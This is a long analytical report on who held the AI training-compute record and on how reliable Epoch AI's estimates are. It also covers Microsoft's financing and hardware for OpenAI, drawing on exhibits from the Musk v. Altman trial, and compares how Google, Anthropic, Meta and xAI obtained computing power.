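| PaLM | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 2.5 | 0.82 |

By this method, we can be 95 per cent sure which of two runs was larger only if their estimates differ by a factor of about 5 when both are Confident, or about 130 when both are Speculative. The record changed hands 14 times, but the new estimate was more than five times the old record only for FLAN and GPT-4, and FLAN's figure is an error. Dropping the doubtful entry for SNM-skip would add a third case, since AlphaGo Fan used nearly seven times as much compute as Seq2Seq.

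### Why the bands may be too wide

The Speculative band includes totals for GPT-4 that are nearly impossible. Its upper end is 6.5e26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. At the leaked utilisation, reaching that total in 100 days would have taken about 700,000 A100s, 28 times the number in the leak. The band's lower end is 6.8e23 FLOP, less than Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a much weaker model.

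This is partly because the label also reflects the entry's dataset size, 4.9 trillion words. Epoch AI derived that figure from a leaked count of 13 trillion tokens, assuming that most of them were text, that OpenAI trained on the text twice, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. The word count could be badly wrong without affecting the compute estimate, which is based on the hardware.

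Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least the 1e25 FLOP that Inflection reported for its predecessor, because the newer model did better on various benchmarks. If both are right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, which is well inside the range estimated for it. This is weak outside support for that estimate, because Inflection may have relied on the same leak as everyone else.

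Hardware limits also constrain how much compute some older models could have used. Meena trained for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips and would have needed 96 per cent utilisation to match GPT-3's training compute, a rate no large run achieves. AlphaStar is harder to rule out. If DeepMind's "TPUs" were boards of four chips, AlphaStar could have matched GPT-3 at 44 per cent utilisation, although a complicated game-playing system would probably have achieved less.

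Assuming independent errors also overstates the uncertainty in the order of two runs when their estimates share a method. GPT-3 and Jurassic-1-Jumbo had nearly identical designs and the same number of training tokens, so any flaw in the formula for counting operations would affect both estimates alike and leave their order unchanged.

The compute estimate for Gemini comes partly from comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models. If GPT-4 was among them, an error in GPT-4's compute estimate would push Gemini's in the same direction. With Speculative bands, the probability that Gemini was larger rises from 0.61 to 0.66 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.82 if the correlation is 0.9.

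But the bands don't account for mistakes or changes of definition. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero fell by a factor of about 500, far outside even a Speculative band, although there was no new information about what DeepMind's computers had done. The probabilities above assume that the inputs are right and that people agree on what to count.

Overestimates distort a list of records more than underestimates do. An underestimated run usually drops off the list, but an overestimated one can become a false record and hide the true records that follow, as FLAN does with Megatron-Turing NLG and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. False records become more likely as a database includes more estimates.

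### Runs that nobody disclosed

A company might leave a training run unpublished because it supports a commercial product, could reveal something to competitors, or failed. In 2024 Epoch AI said that makers of products such as cybersecurity software and custom chatbots rarely give technical details. It also said that several image and video generators might be near the compute frontier, and that laboratories may train large models and keep them secret, though it didn't know how many such models there were.

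Even when a product has been announced, outsiders may not know whose model it uses. Epoch AI could not tell whether Microsoft's Azure chatbots used Microsoft's own models or GPT-4. ByteDance's chatbot Tako almost certainly did not use GPT-4, but its training compute was unknown.

Epoch AI's 86 possible additions to its 2024 list of large models don't help test the ranking for years before 2022, because Epoch only considered models published in 2022 or later. No similar list of candidates exists for the 2010s.

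Companies published much more about their largest language models in 2020 than in 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-3's parameter count, training tokens and total compute. In April 2022, Google gave PaLM's parameter count and training tokens, as well as the number of chips and their utilisation. Less than a year later, OpenAI disclosed none of this for GPT-4, and in May 2023 Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 from their count of adopted innovations because too little was known about how OpenAI and Google had built them.

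Only nine of the 33 models above 1e25 FLOP in Epoch AI's 2025 list have a High-precision estimate. They come from ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, Huawei and xAI, and none are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Unless its estimates are too high, the list gives a minimum for the largest run at each date, because missing runs could only raise the record. Their effect on the ranking of companies is less predictable, though the list generally favours companies that publish quickly and in detail. OpenAI's ranking benefited in 2021 because DeepMind had trained Gopher but not yet published it, and Google's benefited in late 2022 from a similar delay with OpenAI's GPT-4.

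An unpublished run is most likely to have beaten the record when the record was low compared with what a large company could easily run. Facebook's record of 8.7e21 FLOP stood from May 2018 to September 2019. At 40 per cent utilisation, the TPU Pod that Google later used for Meena could have done that much computation in about two days. One unpublished Google translation model or advertising system could therefore have ended Facebook's lead.

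GPT-4's record would have been far harder to beat in secret. Google's PaLM cluster, with 6,144 chips at 46 per cent utilisation, would have needed about ten months to match it. Beating it would have required a much bigger cluster or a very long run, which few companies could have managed in early 2023.

### Whether the 2023 conclusion holds

Cottier and colleagues considered undisclosed training runs the main weakness of their analysis, but they expected their overall findings to hold because the database had broad coverage and was updated regularly.

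Six of the study's eight changes of leader are still in the current table, and correcting FLAN restores a seventh, Megatron-Turing NLG. The eighth, AlphaGo Master, does not hold up, and it led the study's list for about four of the nearly nine years covered. On current figures, six different organisations held the record at some point during those four years.

So the authors were too confident. The list changed mainly because Epoch AI recounted runs it already knew about, not because of the problem they had stressed, and a regularly updated database makes that kind of change more likely. Epoch AI's 2022 paper on compute trends, which Besiroglu also co-wrote, had warned that incorrect calculations could be a significant source of error, since outsiders had suggested few corrections. It also found that record runs after 2015 appeared to grow noticeably more slowly with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo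 Zero included than without them.

The broadest part of their conclusion holds in every variant here. Google and DeepMind together led for most of the period from 2012 to 2023, Google led when it published PaLM in April 2022, and OpenAI led from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until at least December. OpenAI's lead in 2020 and 2021 does not hold in every variant, because it depends on leaving out AlphaGo Zero's self-play or accepting one of the lower estimates of it. The separate leads of Facebook, NVIDIA, AI21 and Baidu are even less firm.

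## What Microsoft supplied to OpenAI

Microsoft gave OpenAI money, a large computer designed for training its models, and priority access to scarce chips. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. He sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused them of abandoning OpenAI's non-profit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

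GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reviewed more than 200 of the emails, slide decks and depositions that became public. Musk's lawyers picked many of these to support his claims, so they are a partial record. But the emails show what executives thought at the time, so they are better evidence than the executives' later testimony.

### Discounted computing, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began as a non-profit and did its early research on Amazon's cloud. According to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among the exhibits, Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract that came up for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft then offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to Altman's summary of the terms in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails. Altman had earlier described the deal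 to Musk as a $50 million donation over three years, which is the same offer minus OpenAI's payment. In November 2016 the companies announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would be OpenAI's main supplier.

Even at these prices, OpenAI had very little hardware compared with Google. In July 2017 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He was guessing from outside both companies, though he had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI. Even if his figure for Google Brain was ten times too high, Google Brain still had about 17 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

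A month earlier, Sutskever had explained why cluster size had started to matter. In the past, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single large one, so a university group could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on one experiment. Sutskever thought 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

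OpenAI needed computing power most urgently for its Dota 2 project. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest NVIDIA GPUs. Altman followed up in August and put the cost at about $300 million at Azure's list prices, only part of which OpenAI could pay, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). OpenAI spent $28.7 million in total that year, according to the tax return data on ProPublica's page *Openai Inc*.

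Microsoft refused to take on OpenAI's Dota 2 project. Jason Zander, one of its cloud executives, liked the publicity the project would bring but wrote that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI contracted with Google instead, according to GeekWire. If so, OpenAI Five, which arguably held the compute record in April 2019, depended on machines rented from Google, the company OpenAI most wanted to catch.

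By January 2018 Microsoft's executives doubted that the relationship was worth much. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Microsoft got no access to the technology and little publicity. The main argument for continuing was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left, which worried both Scott and Zander.

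OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing rose from almost $8 million in 2017 to $30.6 million in 2018. The 2018 figure appears in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a rendering of that year's tax return. Cloud computing made up 59 per cent of OpenAI's expenses that year, about twice what it paid its staff. If OpenAI booked only what it paid, these sums understate how much computing it used, because under the 2016 Azure terms each dollar bought six dollars' worth at list prices.

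Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified at the trial that the company spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017, Quartz (2026) reported. That figure is hard to reconcile with the tax returns, which list $12.9 million for all of OpenAI's 2017 expenses other than staff. Brockman was probably thinking of 2018, or valuing discounted computing at closer to its list price.

### The capped-profit company

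OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing, according to a 2024 OpenAI post about its dispute with Musk. Donors gave the non-profit about $97 million from 2016 to 2018.

Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the research out of its profits. OpenAI's other leaders declined, and Musk left the board. In December 2018 he wrote to them that he saw a 0 per cent chance of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

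A non-profit can't sell shares, so it has little to offer an investor who wants a return. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created OpenAI LP, a company under the non-profit's control. Investors' returns were capped at a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap would constrain anyone, observing in an internal email that July that it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies.

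The new company also makes OpenAI's computing harder to trace. The non-profit's reported expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, evidently because most of the work had moved to OpenAI LP, which didn't have to publish a tax return.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Eighteen months after its executives complained about OpenAI, Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in it. The best explanation is in Nadella and Scott's June 2019 email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

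Scott admitted he had dismissed the game-playing systems of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as stunts. He changed his mind when those labs used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Google had published the design of BERT, its 2018 language model, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had a year's head start in putting the model into products and moving on to larger ones. He thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

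Microsoft must have spent nearly all of those six months getting its machines, networks and software to work together on one model. A shortage of chips had little to do with the delay, since training BERT took 2.8e20 FLOP, which 100 V100s at 30 per cent utilisation could do in less than a day.

Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, saying it explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. He evidently saw OpenAI partly as a demanding customer that would force Azure to improve. According to Nadella's deposition, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop its own AI instead. Nadella said he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives.

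### The July 2019 agreement

The companies announced the investment on July 22, 2019. Microsoft (2019) described three parts to the partnership:

- the two companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology in Azure;
- OpenAI would move its services to Azure and use it to develop new AI;
- Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results.

OpenAI (2019) said that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product could have raised the money but would have changed its focus. It planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead.

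The documents that GeekWire examined include terms that neither company announced. Microsoft had an option to invest a second billion dollars and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI LP needed approval from a majority of its outside investors, weighted by contribution, for major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block any of these decisions. That share implies that the other investors together had put in only about $180 million.

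In 2019, both companies denied that the billion dollars was cloud credit, a balance OpenAI could use only on Azure, though people often describe it that way. Altman called the investment "cash" in Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019), and a Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget that none of it would be Azure credits. Blockport's *Nadella*, a brief account of the 2026 trial, reports that Nadella testified the agreement began with about $1 billion in cloud services. The 2019 statements are better evidence because they are specific and come from both sides of the deal.

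OpenAI could pay salaries with cash but not with Azure credits, but Azure's exclusivity meant that any cash it spent on cloud computing went back to Microsoft. Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

During the partnership, Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how, an exclusive licence to use and sell its technology, and income from Azure fees, profit-sharing and equity, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). This was a much better deal than the one Microsoft rejected in 2017, when OpenAI offered little beyond publicity.

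### The 2020 supercomputer and GPT-3

Microsoft announced the first large result of the agreement, a supercomputer, at its developer conference in May 2020. It had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server. Microsoft said that it had built the machine with OpenAI and exclusively for OpenAI, and that the machine would rank among the world's five fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers. Microsoft based that ranking on its own comparison with the TOP500, the standard list of supercomputers.

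The ratio of about 28 CPU cores to every GPU is far higher than training a language model requires. OpenAI probably wanted the cores for projects like its Dota 2 system, in which CPUs run thousands of copies of the game while GPUs train the network.

OpenAI published GPT-3 nine days after the announcement. It isn't certain whether OpenAI trained the model on this machine or on an earlier cluster. Brown and colleagues wrote only that they used V100s in part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft, and Microsoft's announcement mentioned neither GPT-3 nor the type of GPU.

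The two descriptions fit together well. NVIDIA introduced the A100, the V100's successor, days before Microsoft's announcement, so a machine that already had 10,000 GPUs almost certainly used V100s. A 2021 paper on carbon emissions by Patterson and colleagues also based its figures for GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, although they may have taken that number from Microsoft's announcement.

On the other hand, OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 some time before the paper came out, when the supercomputer may still have been under construction. OpenAI probably trained the model on this supercomputer or on the part that was ready first, but it may have used an earlier, smaller Azure cluster. Microsoft supplied the hardware in either case.

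### How the partnership made larger runs possible

The most basic thing OpenAI lacked was the capital to keep a large machine all year. At an assumed price of $2 per V100-hour, keeping 10,000 V100s for a year costs about $175 million, three and a half times OpenAI's 2018 revenue. A single training run was much less expensive. GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP take about 2.3 million V100-hours at 30 per cent utilisation, which comes to less than $5 million at the same price, and OpenAI could have paid that out of its 2018 budget. But no cloud company would build a special machine for one customer to rent for a few days. Having the machine all year let OpenAI run the smaller tests that came before GPT-3, and start again if something went wrong.

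Microsoft also put the chips into one tightly connected cluster. Solving the chip-time formula for time gives the number of days that training GPT-3 would take on V100s, which peak at 125 trillion FLOP per second.

| V100s | At 30 per cent utilisation | At 20 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 162 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

The first row corresponds to the number of GPUs OpenAI had in July 2017, although V100s were faster than most of the chips it could have owned then. The 14.8 days that Patterson and colleagues give for training GPT-3 imply a utilisation of about 20 per cent.

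A thousand V100s could therefore have trained GPT-3, but the run would have lasted three to five months. Sutskever had argued in his July 2017 email that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of an experiment that lasts longer. At 30 per cent utilisation, the 10,000-GPU machine could have trained GPT-3 in just under 10 days.

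The table's figures hold only if utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows, which requires a very fast network. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, more than ten times the memory of a V100, so the developer has to split the model across many GPUs. Several copies of the split model process different parts of each batch. After every batch, the copies have to average their corrections before any can continue.

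OpenAI trained GPT-3 in batches of 3.2 million tokens. Each batch takes:

6 × 175 billion × 3.2 million ≈ 3.4e18 FLOP

The full cluster would do that in about 9 seconds at 30 per cent utilisation. If each copy of the model occupies 16 servers, each server holds about 22 gigabytes of corrections and must send about twice that amount to average them by a standard method. Sending it takes 0.9 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and 35 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for rented servers in those years.

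If the GPUs had to wait for each exchange to finish, the slower network would make the run more than four times as long. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending corrections while other calculations continue, but 9 seconds of calculation can overlap with at most 9 of the 35 seconds of delay. Splitting the model adds more traffic because servers must also exchange intermediate results within each batch. Ten thousand GPUs spread across a cloud would therefore have been far less useful for GPT-3 than the same GPUs in one machine.

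Microsoft's engineering help is harder to measure. Altman said that Microsoft had been able to build the dream system OpenAI described, which suggests that OpenAI supplied much of the specification. Microsoft had also written DeepSpeed, software that reduces the computing power needed to train large models across many machines, but neither company said that OpenAI used it for GPT-3. Given what Scott had written about BERT a year earlier, Microsoft's engineers probably learned at least as much about large training runs from OpenAI as they taught it.

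OpenAI also got priority over Microsoft's own researchers. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build a second such machine for itself, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft used an NVIDIA supercomputer for Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021, which fits this account but is weak evidence for it, because the run was also a test of the two companies' software.

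### The cluster for GPT-4

In March 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on another investment of up to $2 billion, which they kept secret until January 2023. Altman had been eager to close the deal, telling Microsoft's negotiators in February 2021 that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them a lot of money quickly.

The next big machine was for GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model, it said it had worked with Azure to design a supercomputer from the ground up and had trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the system, but it did not give the machine's size. According to the leak Patel and Wong published, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days.

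On those figures, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. The breakdown of that increase below assumes that GPT-3 used the whole 10,000-GPU machine at 30 per cent utilisation.

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Higher combined peak speed (2.5 times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast) | 6.2 |
| Longer run (95 days instead of 9.7) | 9.8 |
| Higher utilisation (34 per cent instead of 30) | 1.1 |

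The longer run contributed more to the increase in training compute than the bigger machine did. If GPT-3 used only part of the 2020 cluster, more of the increase came from hardware. Either way, OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4 in a reasonable time on the older machine, because 10,000 V100s would have needed about 21 months.

### What the GPT-4 run cost

Published estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 range from about $63 million to more than $100 million.

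| Origin | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 leak | about $63 million | $1 for each hour on an A100 |
| Stanford HAI's 2024 survey | about $78 million | Estimated cloud rental prices |
| Altman, April 2023 | more than $100 million | Not stated |

The leaked figure is slightly higher than its own inputs imply. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, or $54 million to $60 million at a dollar per chip-hour. The leaked figure's main weakness is the assumed price of a dollar an hour, which was well below what most Azure customers paid for an A100.

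Altman was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. His answer may have included experiments, failed runs or salaries, which the other two estimates leave out. None of these figures is what OpenAI paid Microsoft, since the companies have not published OpenAI's price per GPU-hour.

Renting the chips for three months is also much cheaper than buying them. On the rough assumption that each A100 cost $15,000, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster cost about $375 million. Microsoft had to find that money and the data-centre space before OpenAI could start the run, and it risked nobody wanting such a large cluster afterwards.

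### The January 2023 investment

In April 2022, Microsoft was preparing its largest investment in OpenAI. That month, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM, which had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers before Microsoft became the more important company.

Altman told Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investments, according to her testimony. She wrote in her notes that this was the goal people cited most in 2022.

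In January 2023 the companies announced the extension, under which Microsoft invested another $10 billion, for a total of about $13 billion, and Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later but had finished training it in August 2022, so the new money couldn't have paid for that run, though people often connect the two. Microsoft's investments of 2019 and 2021 paid for it, along with whatever Microsoft spent on the cluster itself. At most, the talks about a larger deal made Microsoft more willing to build the cluster.

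OpenAI also needed a lot of computing to serve its users. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Much of the later money and hardware therefore went to running models for customers rather than training larger ones.

In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft president Brad Smith projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through OpenAI, according to Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals (Quartz, 2026).

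### The end of exclusivity

OpenAI's need for computing eventually outgrew what Microsoft was willing or able to supply alone. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another supplier only if Microsoft declined.

Microsoft held its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work for nine months. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a more conventional one, which required Microsoft's approval under the 2019 agreement. Microsoft ended up with a 27 per cent stake and no cap on its returns, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal.

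The new agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI developed artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system as capable as human experts in most fields. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

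Six days after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, its first cloud supplier. OpenAI's commitment to Azure was still more than six times as large.

The companies loosened the arrangement again in 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all of its products on any cloud. Brockman testified in May that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, about 1,600 times what the non-profit reported spending on cloud computing in 2018.

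## How far the partnership explains the change

Cottier and colleagues wrote only that the partnership with Microsoft had "assisted" OpenAI's rapid scaling. Their one source for this was OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the deal, which described plans rather than results. People often make the stronger claim that OpenAI overtook Google because it had Microsoft's cloud. We can test this by looking at when OpenAI grew and at how other companies did with and without a cloud partner.

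### Growth before and after the investment

OpenAI's largest training run grew by a larger factor in the two years before Microsoft's July 2019 investment than in the four years after it. The million-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues reported starts near 2e19 FLOP in about 2017. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had used 6.9e22 FLOP.

| Period | Growth of OpenAI's largest run |
|---|---|
| 2017 to April 2019 | about 3,500-fold |
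| April 2019 to March 2023 | about 300-fold |

During the first period, OpenAI relied on donations and discounted cloud computing, and it apparently rented machines from Google for the Dota 2 project. By the end of that period, it arguably held the record for the largest training run.

The second period cost far more than the first. OpenAI went from a training run that a non-profit could afford to one that needed a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the growth rates understate what Microsoft contributed.

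A better measure of the partnership's effect is how long OpenAI would have taken without Microsoft's machines, and whether anyone would have overtaken it first. A thousand well-connected V100s could have trained GPT-3 in three to five months, at a price OpenAI could afford. No larger run appeared until August 2021, so OpenAI could have published GPT-3 several months late and still set the record.

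GPT-4 had much less room for delay. OpenAI began training it around May 2022, if the leaked duration is right. On the 10,000 V100s of the 2020 cluster, the run would have taken about 21 months and ended in early 2024, after Google DeepMind had announced Gemini. Without the newer cluster, GPT-4 would probably never have held the record. OpenAI needed another company to build it such a machine, though a different cloud company might have done so.

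### Google's hardware in 2020

Google could have trained a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did. By October 2019 it had TPU Pods of 1,024 chips, and it trained Meena on one for 30 days. At the same speed, that Pod would have completed GPT-3's 3.1e23 FLOP of training in about 12 weeks. Google's later LaMDA run, which was slightly larger than GPT-3's, took 58 days on the same number and type of chips.

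Nobody outside Google knows how many such Pods it had. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems built since 2019, but its data on TPUs is limited because Google says so little about where it installs them. To train Gopher in November and December 2020 at Meena's utilisation, DeepMind would have needed about 2,900 TPU v3 chips, which gives a rough minimum for Google's total.

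The US government also had enough hardware. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 V100s in January 2019, nearly three times as many GPUs as the machine Microsoft built for OpenAI. Summit could have trained GPT-3 in about five days at the utilisation that Patterson and colleagues' figures imply for the original run. But Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest systems of that period mainly did scientific research, and nobody used Summit to train a record language model.

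### Why Google didn't train it first

One explanation is that Google divided its chips among too many projects. David Luan worked at OpenAI and then at Google before running the start-up Adept. According to Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an automated summary of an interview with him, Luan blamed Google's system for allocating resources, the "Brain Credit Marketplace". The name suggests that researchers had credits to spend on chips. If so, anyone who wanted a very large run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their credits.

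Google's published runs fit Luan's account. T5-11B, AlphaStar, Meena, mT5-XXL and Switch together took about 4.2e23 FLOP, a third more than GPT-3, but Google and DeepMind spread that compute over five projects in two laboratories. Luan isn't a neutral witness, since he had worked for OpenAI. His account also doesn't explain how DeepMind assembled the chips for Gopher within about six months of GPT-3's publication.

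Research priorities probably mattered too, though the evidence is mostly what the laboratories chose to train. DeepMind's record runs up to 2019 all trained systems to play games. Google's language researchers used T5 mainly to compare training methods, and Meena was an attempt at a better chatbot. None of these projects was designed to test what a language model a hundred times larger would do.

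Google's caution about products is a weaker explanation. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google to start the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Shazeer called Google too risk-averse in developing AI. Such caution may well explain why Google didn't release a chatbot before ChatGPT, but a company can train a model without releasing it, as Google did with Meena.

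Caution could still have given Google less reason to train. Its record run of 2016, GNMT, was so large because Google Translate needed it. Google had no such reason to commit chips to a language model with no planned product.

OpenAI also had a specific reason to expect a larger model to be worth the money. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the prediction error, or loss, followed a simple rule when the size of the model suited the compute available:

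loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The 165-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should lower it by about 22 per cent. These gains are modest for so much compute, but they were predictable, and the trend showed no sign of stopping. Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, with a smaller increase in data. OpenAI followed that advice with GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

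"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" came out four months before GPT-3, so Google's researchers could read it too. OpenAI's advantage was that its leaders already believed the paper's conclusion. Sutskever had been arguing since 2017 that progress came from big experiments, and OpenAI was small enough to use most of its computing power on one.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that in 2020 OpenAI concentrated its resources on a bet that Google also had the resources to make. Microsoft's machine made the bet quicker and easier to carry out, but it doesn't explain why Google, which had plenty of chips, didn't make it.

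### Other companies

The companies that chased the record got their hardware in several ways.

| Company | Main source of chips | Known record runs from GPT-3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's cloud from 2019 | GPT-3, GPT-4 |
| Google | Its own TPUs | PaLM, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | NVIDIA's supercomputer | Megatron-Turing NLG |
| Anthropic | Google's and Amazon's clouds | None |
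| Meta | Its own clusters | None |
| xAI | Its own data centre | Grok 3, Grok 4 |

Microsoft and NVIDIA had enough hardware to set one record. Their Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, but it appeared 17 months later. Neither company has set a known record since, so access to chips did not give them a lasting lead.

Microsoft isn't an independent comparison, however, because helping OpenAI left it with less computing power for its own researchers. It may also have seen less reason to compete with OpenAI. The FTC found that executives at one of the three cloud companies it studied had agreed it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI, given their investment in a partner. The published report doesn't identify the company.

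Anthropic is the closest parallel to OpenAI. It was a start-up without its own data centres, and many of its early staff, including Kaplan and McCandlish, came from OpenAI. In July 2023, two years after it started, it released Claude 2, which used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

Most of the money from Anthropic's cloud partners came later. Google had invested $550 million earlier in 2023. Amazon made its deal that September, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. By November 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion, but Anthropic still has no known record-setting training run. Its case suggests that experienced researchers can get close to the frontier on rented machines, and that heavy funding from cloud partners doesn't guarantee the largest run.

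Meta had the chips, but its largest training runs were usually smaller than the leading company's. Even Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024, used less training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Meta needs much of its hardware for the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that these systems used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025.

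xAI took the record without a partnership like OpenAI's. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis was the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of the hardware at $7 billion. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could do Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP in about ten weeks. xAI did use Oracle's cloud as well, at least through 2024, but its own data centre supplied most of its computing.

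A cloud partnership was neither necessary nor sufficient for a record-setting training run. Google and xAI set records without one, while Anthropic had two cloud partners and set none.

But xAI's success doesn't show that OpenAI could have done the same in 2019. Musk could raise billions for Colossus partly because ChatGPT had already shown investors what such a machine might produce. In 2019 OpenAI had no comparable product and had taken in less than $100 million from donors over three years. It needed a partner with suitable data centres, though that partner didn't have to be Microsoft. Only a few companies had such data centres, and Google was OpenAI's main rival, so Microsoft and Amazon were the obvious candidates.

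### Total capacity and the largest run

The size of a company's largest training run is a poor guide to its total computing power. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each leading laboratory uses for research, training and serving customers, measured in H100-equivalents. By its estimate, OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

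The estimates for OpenAI are relatively good because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it used, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9. Epoch AI converts power into chips using NVIDIA's sales in each period. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the 2025 chip total from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and gets 1.64 million.

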